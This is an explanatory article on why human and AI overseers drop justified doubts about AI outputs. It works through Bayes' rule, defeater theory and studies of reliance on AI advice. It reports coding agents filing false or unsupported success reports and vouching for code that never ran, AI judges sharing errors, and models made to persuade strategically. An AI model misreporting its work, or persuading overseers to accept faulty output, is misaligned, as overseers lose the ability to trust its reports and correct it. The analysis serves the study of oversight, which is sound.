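# How convincing but weak evidence ends justified doubts about AI outputs

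## What does it mean to drop a justified doubt about an AI output?

Oversight of an AI system means checking its outputs with the power to accept, correct or reject them. The overseer can be a person, such as a doctor who reviews treatment plans drafted by a program, or an AI judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output is correct or acceptable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including systems for hiring, law enforcement and health care. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, describes the overseer's job as detecting and correcting flawed outputs, and says the evidence that people do it well is uncertain.

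An overseer can fail by never noticing an error, or by noticing that something is wrong, asking about it, and then dropping the doubt for a poor reason. The second failure has had less attention, and it can look ordinary.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software for a developer, reports that it has fixed a fault that made an online shop charge some customers twice, and that all tests pass. The reviewer sees that the tests ran in forty seconds instead of the usual twelve minutes and asks why. The agent replies that the test tool reused stored results for code that had not changed. Test tools do work this way, and the reviewer approves the change. The reply may well be true, but an agent whose tests had skipped the repaired code could have given the same one.

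The story is invented, but its elements are common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents against the record of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record. In all nine, the agent said it had completed the task. Six of the nine came from tasks that required building an agent from scratch, and in four of those six the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

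An agent's report that all tests pass can be true and still be weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of twenty requests and ran hidden tests after each one. The agents relied on tests they had written themselves when they submitted work, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gives more reason to trust agents' reports. It set agents small coding jobs containing a shortcut that makes the work look finished, and most of the fourteen configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. False reports are frequent enough to worry about, but a reviewer who disbelieved every report would usually be wrong.

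### Justified doubts and the answers to them

A justified doubt is a belief that an output may be wrong, based on evidence that makes an error more likely. The test run that took forty seconds is such evidence, because a run that skips the important tests will usually be short. A general dislike of coding agents does not justify a doubt, because it applies equally to their good and bad work.

Under this definition, the output can be right. If the tool had reused valid results and the repair was sound, the reviewer's doubt was still justified when she had it, just as a doctor is right to investigate a lump that turns out to be harmless. Holding on to every doubt is therefore not a virtue. An overseer who did so would avoid overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) but would fall into a great deal of underreliance (rejecting correct output).

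The reviewer received an explanation, which is a statement of why an output is right or how the AI reached it, whether or not it describes what the AI did. She might instead have read the agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, which users sometimes see only as a summary. Or the agent might have offered a demonstration, an observed performance meant to prove that a system or output works, such as placing an order in the shop and showing that the customer paid once. Any of these can be informative. But the fault affected only some customers, so a single order would probably have gone through correctly with or without the repair.

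### Four ways a doubt can end

The reviewer could have run the tests again with the cache switched off. If the test for double charging had then failed, that would have confirmed her doubt. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case. A developer reported missing database tables, and the agent added some code and said that the tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when challenged, and found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment. The restart was a good check because a working repair would have made the errors disappear.

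If the full test run had passed, including a test that reproduces the double charge, it would have resolved the doubt. Evidence resolves a doubt when it ends the doubt and would probably have come out differently if the output were wrong. We can't require certainty, because no set of tests covers everything.

In the story, the reviewer dropped her doubt. She stopped acting on it because the reply satisfied her, although she had obtained no such evidence. She might also have dropped it because it was six in the evening, a release was due, and she was too tired to ask anything. The two cases call for different remedies. An extra hour would help a tired reviewer, who knows that the question is still open and would use the time to look into it. It would be of little use to a reviewer who has accepted the caching story, because she thinks she already has her answer.

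Dropped doubts are hard to count because a project's records show an approval whether a doubt was resolved or dropped. To classify agents' false claims, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. This was a sensible way to find reliable instances, but it misses cases in which a developer challenged a claim, got a plausible reply and moved on. When developers did pursue a doubt and the agent admitted the problem, dealing with it took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's recorded working time.

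### Defeaters

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has terms that fit the reviewer's position. A defeater is information that removes or weakens one's justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, explains the main kinds with an example. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells him that not all swans are white. Herbert's statement is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Next Simon, whom he regards as very reliable, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater. It removes the reason to believe Herbert without giving a reason to think Herbert is wrong, since an incompetent person can be right by accident. Because he no longer has a reason to believe Herbert, his original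 belief is justified again.

The reviewer thinks the fault is gone because the agent reported that "all tests pass." A customer charged twice after the change would rebut that conclusion. The forty-second run undercuts it by making the report weaker evidence that the repair works, without directly indicating that the shop still overcharges. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath describes the general situation as one in which the old ground remains but no longer justifies the belief, and notes that defeat can also merely reduce support. Since caching is common and could explain the short run, the run is best seen as a partial defeater.

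A defeater can also mislead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells a well-known case in which a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then says that Tom was far away and that his identical twin was in the library. She is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, but until the witness learns this, he has good reason to doubt his true belief that Tom stole the book. In the same way, a person can have good reason to doubt an AI output that is correct.

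The agent's reply is presented as a defeater of the defeater. The agent doesn't dispute that the run took forty seconds, but gives a reason why that shouldn't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good example of a successful defeater of this kind. Someone sees blue widgets on an assembly line and then learns that a blue light is shining on them. He picks one up, carries it out of the light and sees that it is blue. The light is still on, but it no longer gives him a reason for doubt. For the reviewer, carrying the widget out of the light would have meant running the tests without the cache. She instead got something closer to the factory's assurance that the light makes no difference.

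The value of an assurance depends on who gives it. In Pollock's story, the man who discredits Herbert is a separate witness with a good record. In the reviewer's case, the reply came from the agent whose report she doubted, as if Herbert himself had answered the charge of incompetence. How much the reply should reduce her doubt is a question of probability.

### The two-step experiment

An approval does not show whether anyone had a doubt, so experimenters try to record what a person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Usually, the participant studies a case and gives a judgement, then sees the AI's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and gives a final judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used this method. As *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and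 colleagues, 2023) explains, without the first judgement nobody can tell whether a person who ends up with the AI's wrong answer gave up the right answer because of the AI or would have been wrong without it.

The most relevant figure is the right-to-wrong switch rate, which is the share of cases where people switch to the AI's answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The table below shows 1,000 invented judgements on yes-or-no questions.

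| First judgement | AI's answer | Cases | Final judgement agrees with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 580 | 580 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 100 |

The right-to-wrong switch rate is 36 out of 120, or 30%. This loss isn't visible in accuracy, which rises from 70% at the first judgement to 75.4% at the last because 90 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, while 36 switched from right to wrong.

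Published rates of overreliance need to be read carefully for a similar reason. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. By that measure, people over-relied on 136 of the 220 wrong answers in the table, or 62%. Their appendix gives another formula, which divides the switches from right to wrong by all cases of initial disagreement. That gives 36 out of 320, or 11%. Neither rate is wrong, but neither is the share of correct judgements that people abandoned when the AI contradicted them.

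Schemmer and colleagues instead measure "relative self-reliance", the proportion of cases in which a person who was right at first and then received wrong advice still gave the right final answer. On a yes-or-no question, the right-to-wrong switch rate is one minus this number. With more options the two can differ, since a person may abandon the right answer for one that the AI did not suggest. In their experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87%, so they gave up about 28% of the correct judgements that the AI contradicted.

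However, a first answer that differs from the AI's is not quite the same as suspicion. Working alone, those same participants classified 55.5% of the reviews correctly, when chance would give 50%. Many of their correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, and a person who gives up a guess has not dropped a justified doubt. The same caution applies to AI judges. Cuadron and Gupta found that models asked whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time, so they had few well-founded first verdicts to abandon.

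In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used an easier task, predicting whether university students would drop out. Participants were right 65.5% of the time before seeing any advice. They switched in 34% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 48% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. Spillner and colleagues call the first choices "more or less instinctive" and note that the method forces people to make a choice at all. They also found that people who had spent longer on a first choice were less likely to give it up. Switch rates from quick tasks may therefore overstate how easily an overseer gives up a considered doubt. Unlike an answer that merely differs from the AI's, the reviewer's doubt also came with a particular reason that she could have followed up.

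### Direct and indirect evidence

The most direct evidence about dropped doubts comes from studies that record a doubt before showing the evidence against it. Ideally, the overseer marks an output as probably wrong and says why, then sees the explanation and decides again. Two-step experiments that record only a first answer that differs from the AI's provide less direct evidence, for the reasons just given. Logs of developers challenging an agent can be as direct as the ideal study, and more realistic, provided that researchers do not select cases by their outcome.

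Comparisons of acceptance rates between groups are less direct. One group sees the AI's answers alone, another sees them with explanations, and nobody states a view beforehand. If people were randomly assigned to the groups and the second group accepts more wrong answers, the explanations did harm. But the comparison doesn't show whether they ended doubts or kept doubts from arising. In the table, 100 of the 136 accepted errors came from people who had made the same mistake on their own, so they had no correct judgement to abandon.

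The least direct evidence comes from parallels outside AI, such as experiments on how people respond to each other's explanations and excuses. These can suggest why a weak answer satisfies a doubter, but they can't show how often this happens with a coding agent, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything within seconds.

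## How far should a plausible explanation reduce a doubt?

A plausible explanation should reduce a doubt only to the extent that it would have been harder to give if the output were wrong. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, here the chance that the output is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

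odds of error after the evidence = odds of error before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the output is wrong, divided by its probability if the output is right. A ratio of 12 multiplies the odds of error by 12, and a ratio of one-half halves them. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, because the evidence is equally likely whether the output is right or wrong. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such evidence neutral.

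### The forty-second test run in figures

Suppose that one in ten of the coding agent's reports of success is wrong, and that a suspiciously short test run occurs in 60% of wrong reports and 5% of sound ones. Before the reviewer sees the run time, the odds of error are 1 to 9. A short run is 12 times as likely when the report is wrong, so once she notices the forty seconds, the odds become 12 to 9. That is a 57% chance of error, and she is right to stop and ask.

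The agent replies that the test tool reused stored results. Suppose it can offer an equally satisfying explanation in 75% of cases where its work is wrong and 90% of cases where its work is sound. The table shows her doubt after this reply, and then after an independent rerun of the full tests on a machine with no stored results.

| Evidence, in order | Probability if wrong | Probability if sound | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error afterwards |
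|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 10% |
| Short test run | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |
| Satisfying explanation | 75% | 90% | 0.83 | 53% |
| Clean rerun passes | 5% | 98% | 0.05 | 5% |

The explanation lowers her estimate of the probability that the report is wrong from 57% to 53%. In 10,000 reports, she would see 1,050 short runs and hear a satisfying explanation for 855 of them. If she approved all 855, she would let 450 errors through. If she also required the rerun, she would approve about 420 reports, of which 22 or 23 would be wrong.

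The caching story is still highly plausible, because it fits what the reviewer knows about test tools. It may even be true in many cases where the work is faulty, since a tool that mistakes repaired code for unchanged code will skip the tests that matter. But its weight as evidence depends on how much more often the agent could tell such a story about sound work than about faulty work. If the agent could tell it equally often about both, the story has no weight, even if it is certainly true.

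If the reviewer approves only when the chance of error is 5% or less, the explanation alone can justify approval only if the ratio of its availability in wrong cases to its availability in sound cases is about 0.04 or less. Since it is available in 90% of sound cases, it could be available in at most about one in 28 wrong cases. Few people who work with coding agents would accept that figure if asked directly.

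Asking was still worthwhile, mainly because the agent might have failed to give a satisfying explanation. On the assumed figures, that failure has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 (25% if there is an error, 10% if there isn't) and would have raised the chance of error to 77%. Carefully checking the explanation and finding no flaw is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio.

All these numbers are assumptions, and some explanations deserve far more weight. For example, the agent might name the earlier run whose results the tool reused, and the reviewer could confirm that it covered the repaired code. If only 10% of wrong cases could produce an explanation that passes this check, the chance of error would fall from 57% to 13%. The result also depends on the starting error rate. Yang and colleagues found that 37% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim. That isn't a rate of faulty code,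 but if 37% of outputs were wrong, the same short run, explanation and clean rerun would leave a 23% chance of error.

### Several documents from one model

Suppose the reviewer then finds the caching story in the agent's reasoning trace and reads a summary of the session that repeats it. She now has three documents that agree. If each counted separately with a ratio of 0.83, the chance of error would fall from 57% to 44%, and ten such documents would lower it to 18%.

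Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the documents are independent given whether the output is right or wrong, and here they aren't. An agent that has given the caching explanation will usually have a matching trace and summary, whether or not the repair works. The ratio for the trace therefore has to compare how often a matching trace appears in wrong and in sound cases where the explanation has already satisfied her. If it appears in 95% of both, the trace adds nothing and she stays at 53%. The same applies to a demonstration repeated under identical conditions.

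The clean rerun adds evidence because its result depends on the code, not on what the agent wrote about the code. But if the agent also wrote the tests, the rerun is only partly independent of the agent, since one misunderstanding of the fault could make both the repair and its test wrong.

Correlated errors can greatly reduce the evidence that several AI judges provide, even when the judges are separate models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine judges on the same thousand items and found an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* sources whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, but the expected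 number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

Changing the judge helps less than expected because different judges often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous verdict from ten judges had the weight of about three and a half independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Neither the model family nor the style of prompt explained the shared errors in any simple way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging system. Such errors weaken oversight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge passes a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake itself, and that it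 is especially lenient toward models from its own provider.

These experiments compared verdicts from different models. An explanation, a trace and a summary from a single model have more in common than those verdicts do, and a summary written from the trace can't contain any information about the code beyond what is in the trace.

People are prone to count the repetitions anyway. In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*) found that many people, though by no means all, treat correlated signals as independent, so hearing a story retold moves their beliefs too far. A reviewer with the caching story open in three tabs could easily make this mistake.

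### Evidence selected by an interested party

A reviewer may also face evidence that someone has selected to win approval. One result from economics about such evidence is surprisingly optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and a hundred apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are six, because he would have said seven if he had seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since he gains nothing by being vague, he states the exact number even when it is low.

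Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". By the same argument, the reviewer would assume that any relevant test missing from the coding agent's report had failed. An agent that wanted approval and knew she reasoned this way would report every result.

The argument holds only under strong conditions. Buyers must know that the seller has counted the apples, and they must be able to check his statements at almost no cost. Grossman gives an example in which the second condition fails. A doctor can't explain his contribution to the study of ulcers without giving the patient years of medical training. He can say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that is easy to say and nearly impossible to verify. Many explanations of AI outputs are closer to the doctor's claim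 than to a count of apples.

The result also changes when the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts. Milgrom shows that the salesman can then do best by reporting the most favourable ones, and that the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose a faulty change passes 100 of 200 checks. Five checks that the reviewer draws at random would all pass only about 3% of the time, so five passes can be strong evidence that the change is sound. They can be no evidence at all if the agent picked the checks, because it could choose five that pass every time.

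### The prosecutor's investigation

In the disclosure argument, the facts already exist and the seller decides which to reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow asked what an interested party can achieve by designing the test in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%, and the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees these choices, and the prosecutor must by law report whatever the investigation finds.

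Without an investigation the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The chance of guilt given an incriminating result is then 50%, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

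Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's beliefs average out to her starting point. She ends up at 50% in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four, which averages to 30%. (The same rule applies to the reviewer, whose estimate falls slightly, to 53%, in most cases, when she gets a satisfying explanation, and rises to 77% in the rest, when she doesn't.) The investigation doesn't help the judge, because she reaches the right verdict on 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

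Suppose a vendor of coding agents chooses the acceptance test, and a reviewer approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be sound given the test result. If 30% of changes are sound, the test that gets the most changes approved passes every sound change and three-sevenths of the faulty ones. The reviewer then approves 60% of the changes, and half of those are faulty.

Even odds would be a lax standard for payment code, and a stricter one leaves much less room for persuasion. The largest share of changes that any such test can get approved is the initial chance that a change is sound, divided by the chance the reviewer demands. After the short run, the chance of a sound repair is 43%. If she demands 50%, a well-designed test could get at most 86% of such changes approved. If she demands 95%, the maximum falls to 45%, barely more than the 43% that are sound. But a strict standard will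 not protect her if she underestimates how often faulty changes pass the test.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, apply the theory to an AI that knows the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and advises a person who doesn't. The person wants to guess correctly, and the AI's objective is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. When the questions are unrelated, the advice that best serves the AI's objective helps the person no more than guessing from the initial probabilities would, as in the courtroom. When the answers are correlated, the advice can help, but it can never remove more than half of the errors in those initial guesses.

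### A source without a strategy

Language models often don't meet the assumptions behind these results. The prosecutor commits to an investigation whose error rates the judge knows. Some real tests work roughly this way, and Kamenica and Gentzkow point to drug trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance. But the reviewer doesn't know how often this agent gives satisfying explanations for faulty work. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption of prior commitment unrealistic for open conversation, and also drops the assumption that both sides begin with the same beliefs.

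Unlike a seller, who knows what is in the box, a model may have no reliable information about whether its output is right. It may also have no aim of winning approval. It can produce the caching explanation because similar explanations usually follow similar questions in its training text. In that case, if the report doesn't mention the test for double charging, the reviewer can't infer from this silence that the agent ran the test and hid a failure. The agent may never have run it, or may have left a pass out of a short summary. She still lacks the result and should not assume that it was good.

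A model's explanations aren't more trustworthy just because it has no strategy for persuading. If developers train a model on the approval of human raters, and raters also approve of fluent explanations for wrong answers, training will reinforce those explanations even if the model intends nothing by them. Models can also be given a strategy. He et al. found that models are weak at strategic persuasion by default, but became much better when given a method and the relevant probabilities. GPT-5 won acceptance from other models in 98% of cases with one version of the method, compared with 63% with simple conversational instructions.

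A reviewer can apply Bayes' rule without taking a view about intentions, but needs to know how often satisfying explanations accompany wrong outputs and how often they accompany sound ones. A team could estimate both rates by keeping the explanations it receives and later checking whether the outputs were faulty, including the ones it approved.

### Telling better judgement from greater acceptance

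An explanation can make overseers better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or just make them accept more outputs, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends it for studying human oversight.

Treat a wrong output as the signal and a rejection as the alarm. The hit rate is then the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she rejects. Imagine that each output gives her some degree of suspicion, higher on average for wrong outputs but variable for both kinds, and that she rejects whenever her suspicion passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

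d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. An overseer who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones has a d' of 0. Her response criterion is the level of suspicion at which she rejects an output, usually measured as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A positive c means she is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means she rejects readily. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85% have z values of 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5.

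The next table compares three invented conditions.

| Condition | Wrong outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Explanation that only raises acceptance | 60% | 7.6% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Evidence that improves discrimination | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The explanation that only raises acceptance increases the overseer's accuracy from 80% to 89%, because most outputs are sound and she now rejects fewer of them. It also doubles the errors she accepts, from 20 to 40, and she is no better at telling which outputs are wrong. The change is an improvement only if accepting an error is less than 5.6 times as bad as rejecting a sound output. The evidence in the last row raises accuracy to 90% and reduces the accepted errors to 10.

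The same measure applies to the evidence in the running example. Rejecting whenever the agent lacks a satisfying explanation would catch 25% of the wrong cases and reject 10% of the sound ones, which gives a d' of 0.6. Rejecting whenever the clean rerun fails would give a d' of 3.7.

An intervention can change only the criterion, which is how much evidence people require before they decide. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may work the same way. The reviewers would catch more errors but also reject more sound work, which is sometimes the right trade-off.

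*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten datasets on people who received AI advice, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates imply that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, with a d' of about 0.4. People also strongly tended to keep their own answers, which preserved most of their correct judgements but also most of their mistaken ones. Four of the datasets included conditions with explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong in those conditions.

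To better distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, users may need information that varies with correctness. In the theoretical model of *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate AI can be the more useful adviser if its stated confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. An AI that is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong does not give users this information, however accurate it is.

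The d' measure is independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for wrong and sound outputs, and accept-or-reject decisions alone can't show whether it is. Calculating d' also requires the acceptance rates for both kinds of output. An experiment that shows people only wrong outputs can establish that an explanation made them accept more errors, but not whether it made them worse at telling wrong outputs from sound ones or just more willing to accept outputs in general.

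## Do explanations lead people to abandon correct judgements?

Explanations sometimes lead people to abandon correct judgements, although the AI's answer alone can account for more of these changes than the explanation does. The best evidence comes from two experiments that recorded people's judgements before they saw any advice. In both, people without relevant experience abandoned correct judgements especially often when the AI's answer came with a fluent written explanation. Several other experiments found smaller effects or no clear effect, but most of them did not record people's initial judgements.

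### Experiments that recorded a first judgement

In the drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 283 people each judged 15 students from their grades, credits, family background and debts, before and again after seeing the AI's prediction. About a quarter of them saw only the prediction. The others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

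The overall right-to-wrong switch rate of 34% hides large differences between groups:

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Switched when the AI was wrong and they were right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| No experience with AI, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experience with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

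Participants who had no experience with AI and read its reasons as text switched to its answer about three-quarters of the time when it contradicted them, and it made almost no difference whether the AI was right. Based on these switches, their d', a measure of how well they distinguished right from wrong AI answers, was about 0.1, compared with nearly 0.4 for all participants. Experienced participants did better with text explanations, but with bar charts they switched to wrong answers slightly more often than to right ones.

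These subgroup rates are rough, because Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and looked for patterns after collecting the data. They describe the rates in the last three rows without testing the differences. In their statistical model of switching, a text explanation multiplied the odds of a switch by 6.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7. Texts therefore probably made people switch more, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The model also combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so it can't show that texts made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

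The design adds another uncertainty because the groups used different versions of the AI. Participants who saw no explanation were in a first round, where the researchers had scripted the AI's answers. Those who saw texts or bar charts were in a second round, with a working model that the researchers had limited to the same accuracy. The two versions may have made mistakes about different students, which matters because some mistakes are easier to believe than others.

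It is also unclear how closely people read the explanations. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer for that student, and 87% of the participants who were shown it failed to follow it. But this was the easiest case in the set, and the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't, so the instruction appeared where they had the least reason to read. The result doesn't show that they ignored explanations that contradicted them. Some of them may still have responded to the presence of reasons without weighing them, and we can't tell from the experiment how many.

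In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training whether moles in photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. Each person judged twelve photographs, and the AI was correct on ten of them. With the AI's help, participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

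Every participant who received advice saw the AI's verdict and its stated confidence. Some saw only these, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's verdict | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
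|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These changes are in percentage points, although Xu and colleagues write them with a percent sign and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes a decline of about 21%. The arithmetic confirms the unit, since ten gains of 13.4 and two losses of 21.1 average almost exactly 7.7 over the twelve photographs.

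When the AI was wrong, people who had made the same mistake already agreed with it and had little reason to change, so nearly all of the 21.1-point loss must have come from people who had been right. Dividing the loss by the share of people who were right at first about the photographs the AI got wrong gives the rate at which people abandoned correct judgements. If that share was 70%, close to the average for all photographs, people gave up 30% of their correct judgements with a written explanation and 21% with the verdict alone. If those photographs were harder for people too, and only half the first judgements were right, the rates were 42% and 29%.

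The result is easier to understand in light of how the explanations were produced. A separate image classifier reached the verdict, and the language model then gave reasons for it. If the classifier had reached the opposite verdict, the language model would have given reasons for that one instead. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely described features that were not in the photograph. More often, they applied ambiguous criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. In one case, the AI classified an atypical but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text noted that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but atypical harmless moles can also be asymmetrical. A reader without medical training could see that the halves differed but had no way of knowing that this was only weak evidence of cancer.

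The quality of the explanations mattered surprisingly little to these readers. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations had a more noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar photographs if the dermatologists had rated them poorly. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so people who had been misled were less likely to feel unsure.

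### How much of the loss comes from the explanation?

In the mole experiment, most of the loss when the AI was wrong came from its verdict. People lost 14.6 points when they saw only the verdict and 21.1 when they also saw a written explanation, so the explanation accounts for 6.5 points, or about three-tenths of the loss. That estimate is uncertain. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants, the extra loss was 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

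A headline figure such as "accuracy fell by 21%" overstates the effect of explanations, since many people will give up a correct judgement simply because an AI disagrees with them. Sometimes this is sensible. Participants were right about 70% of the time and the AI about 83%. Someone who knew only those two figures would do best to follow the AI on every photograph, which would mean giving up every correct judgement that it contradicted.

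In the table, the types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and the loss in every row is between 1.5 and 1.7 times the gain. This is roughly the pattern to expect if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them recognise its mistakes.

Whether the written explanation improves average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the verdict alone, the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a more or less reliable AI, the explanation would raise their average accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. But they would also accept more wrong verdicts unless the AI was always right.

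### More agreement without better decisions

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a real selection process. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, was screening proposals for a global health competition, and 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. They made some decisions without AI, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, and some with a recommendation and written reasons. Here too, evaluators followed the recommendation more often when they saw reasons, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

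*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on the latest version of the study, which looks more closely at the mistakes. The researchers call it a "productive override" when an evaluator correctly goes against a flawed recommendation. Written reasons made these overrides less common, especially when the AI recommended rejection. As a result, evaluators rejected substantially more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to people reading a persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

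These errors are serious in such a competition because nobody looks again at a rejected proposal. But the study is only indirect evidence about whether people drop their doubts, since evaluators did not record an opinion before they saw the recommendation. "Wrong" here also means only that the expert panel disagreed, a weaker standard than a biopsy of a mole.

Two experiments from 2026 found less harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1's advice was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.515). With explanations, they accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% without, a statistically significant difference.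 Overall, explanations improved decision accuracy by about three percentage points.

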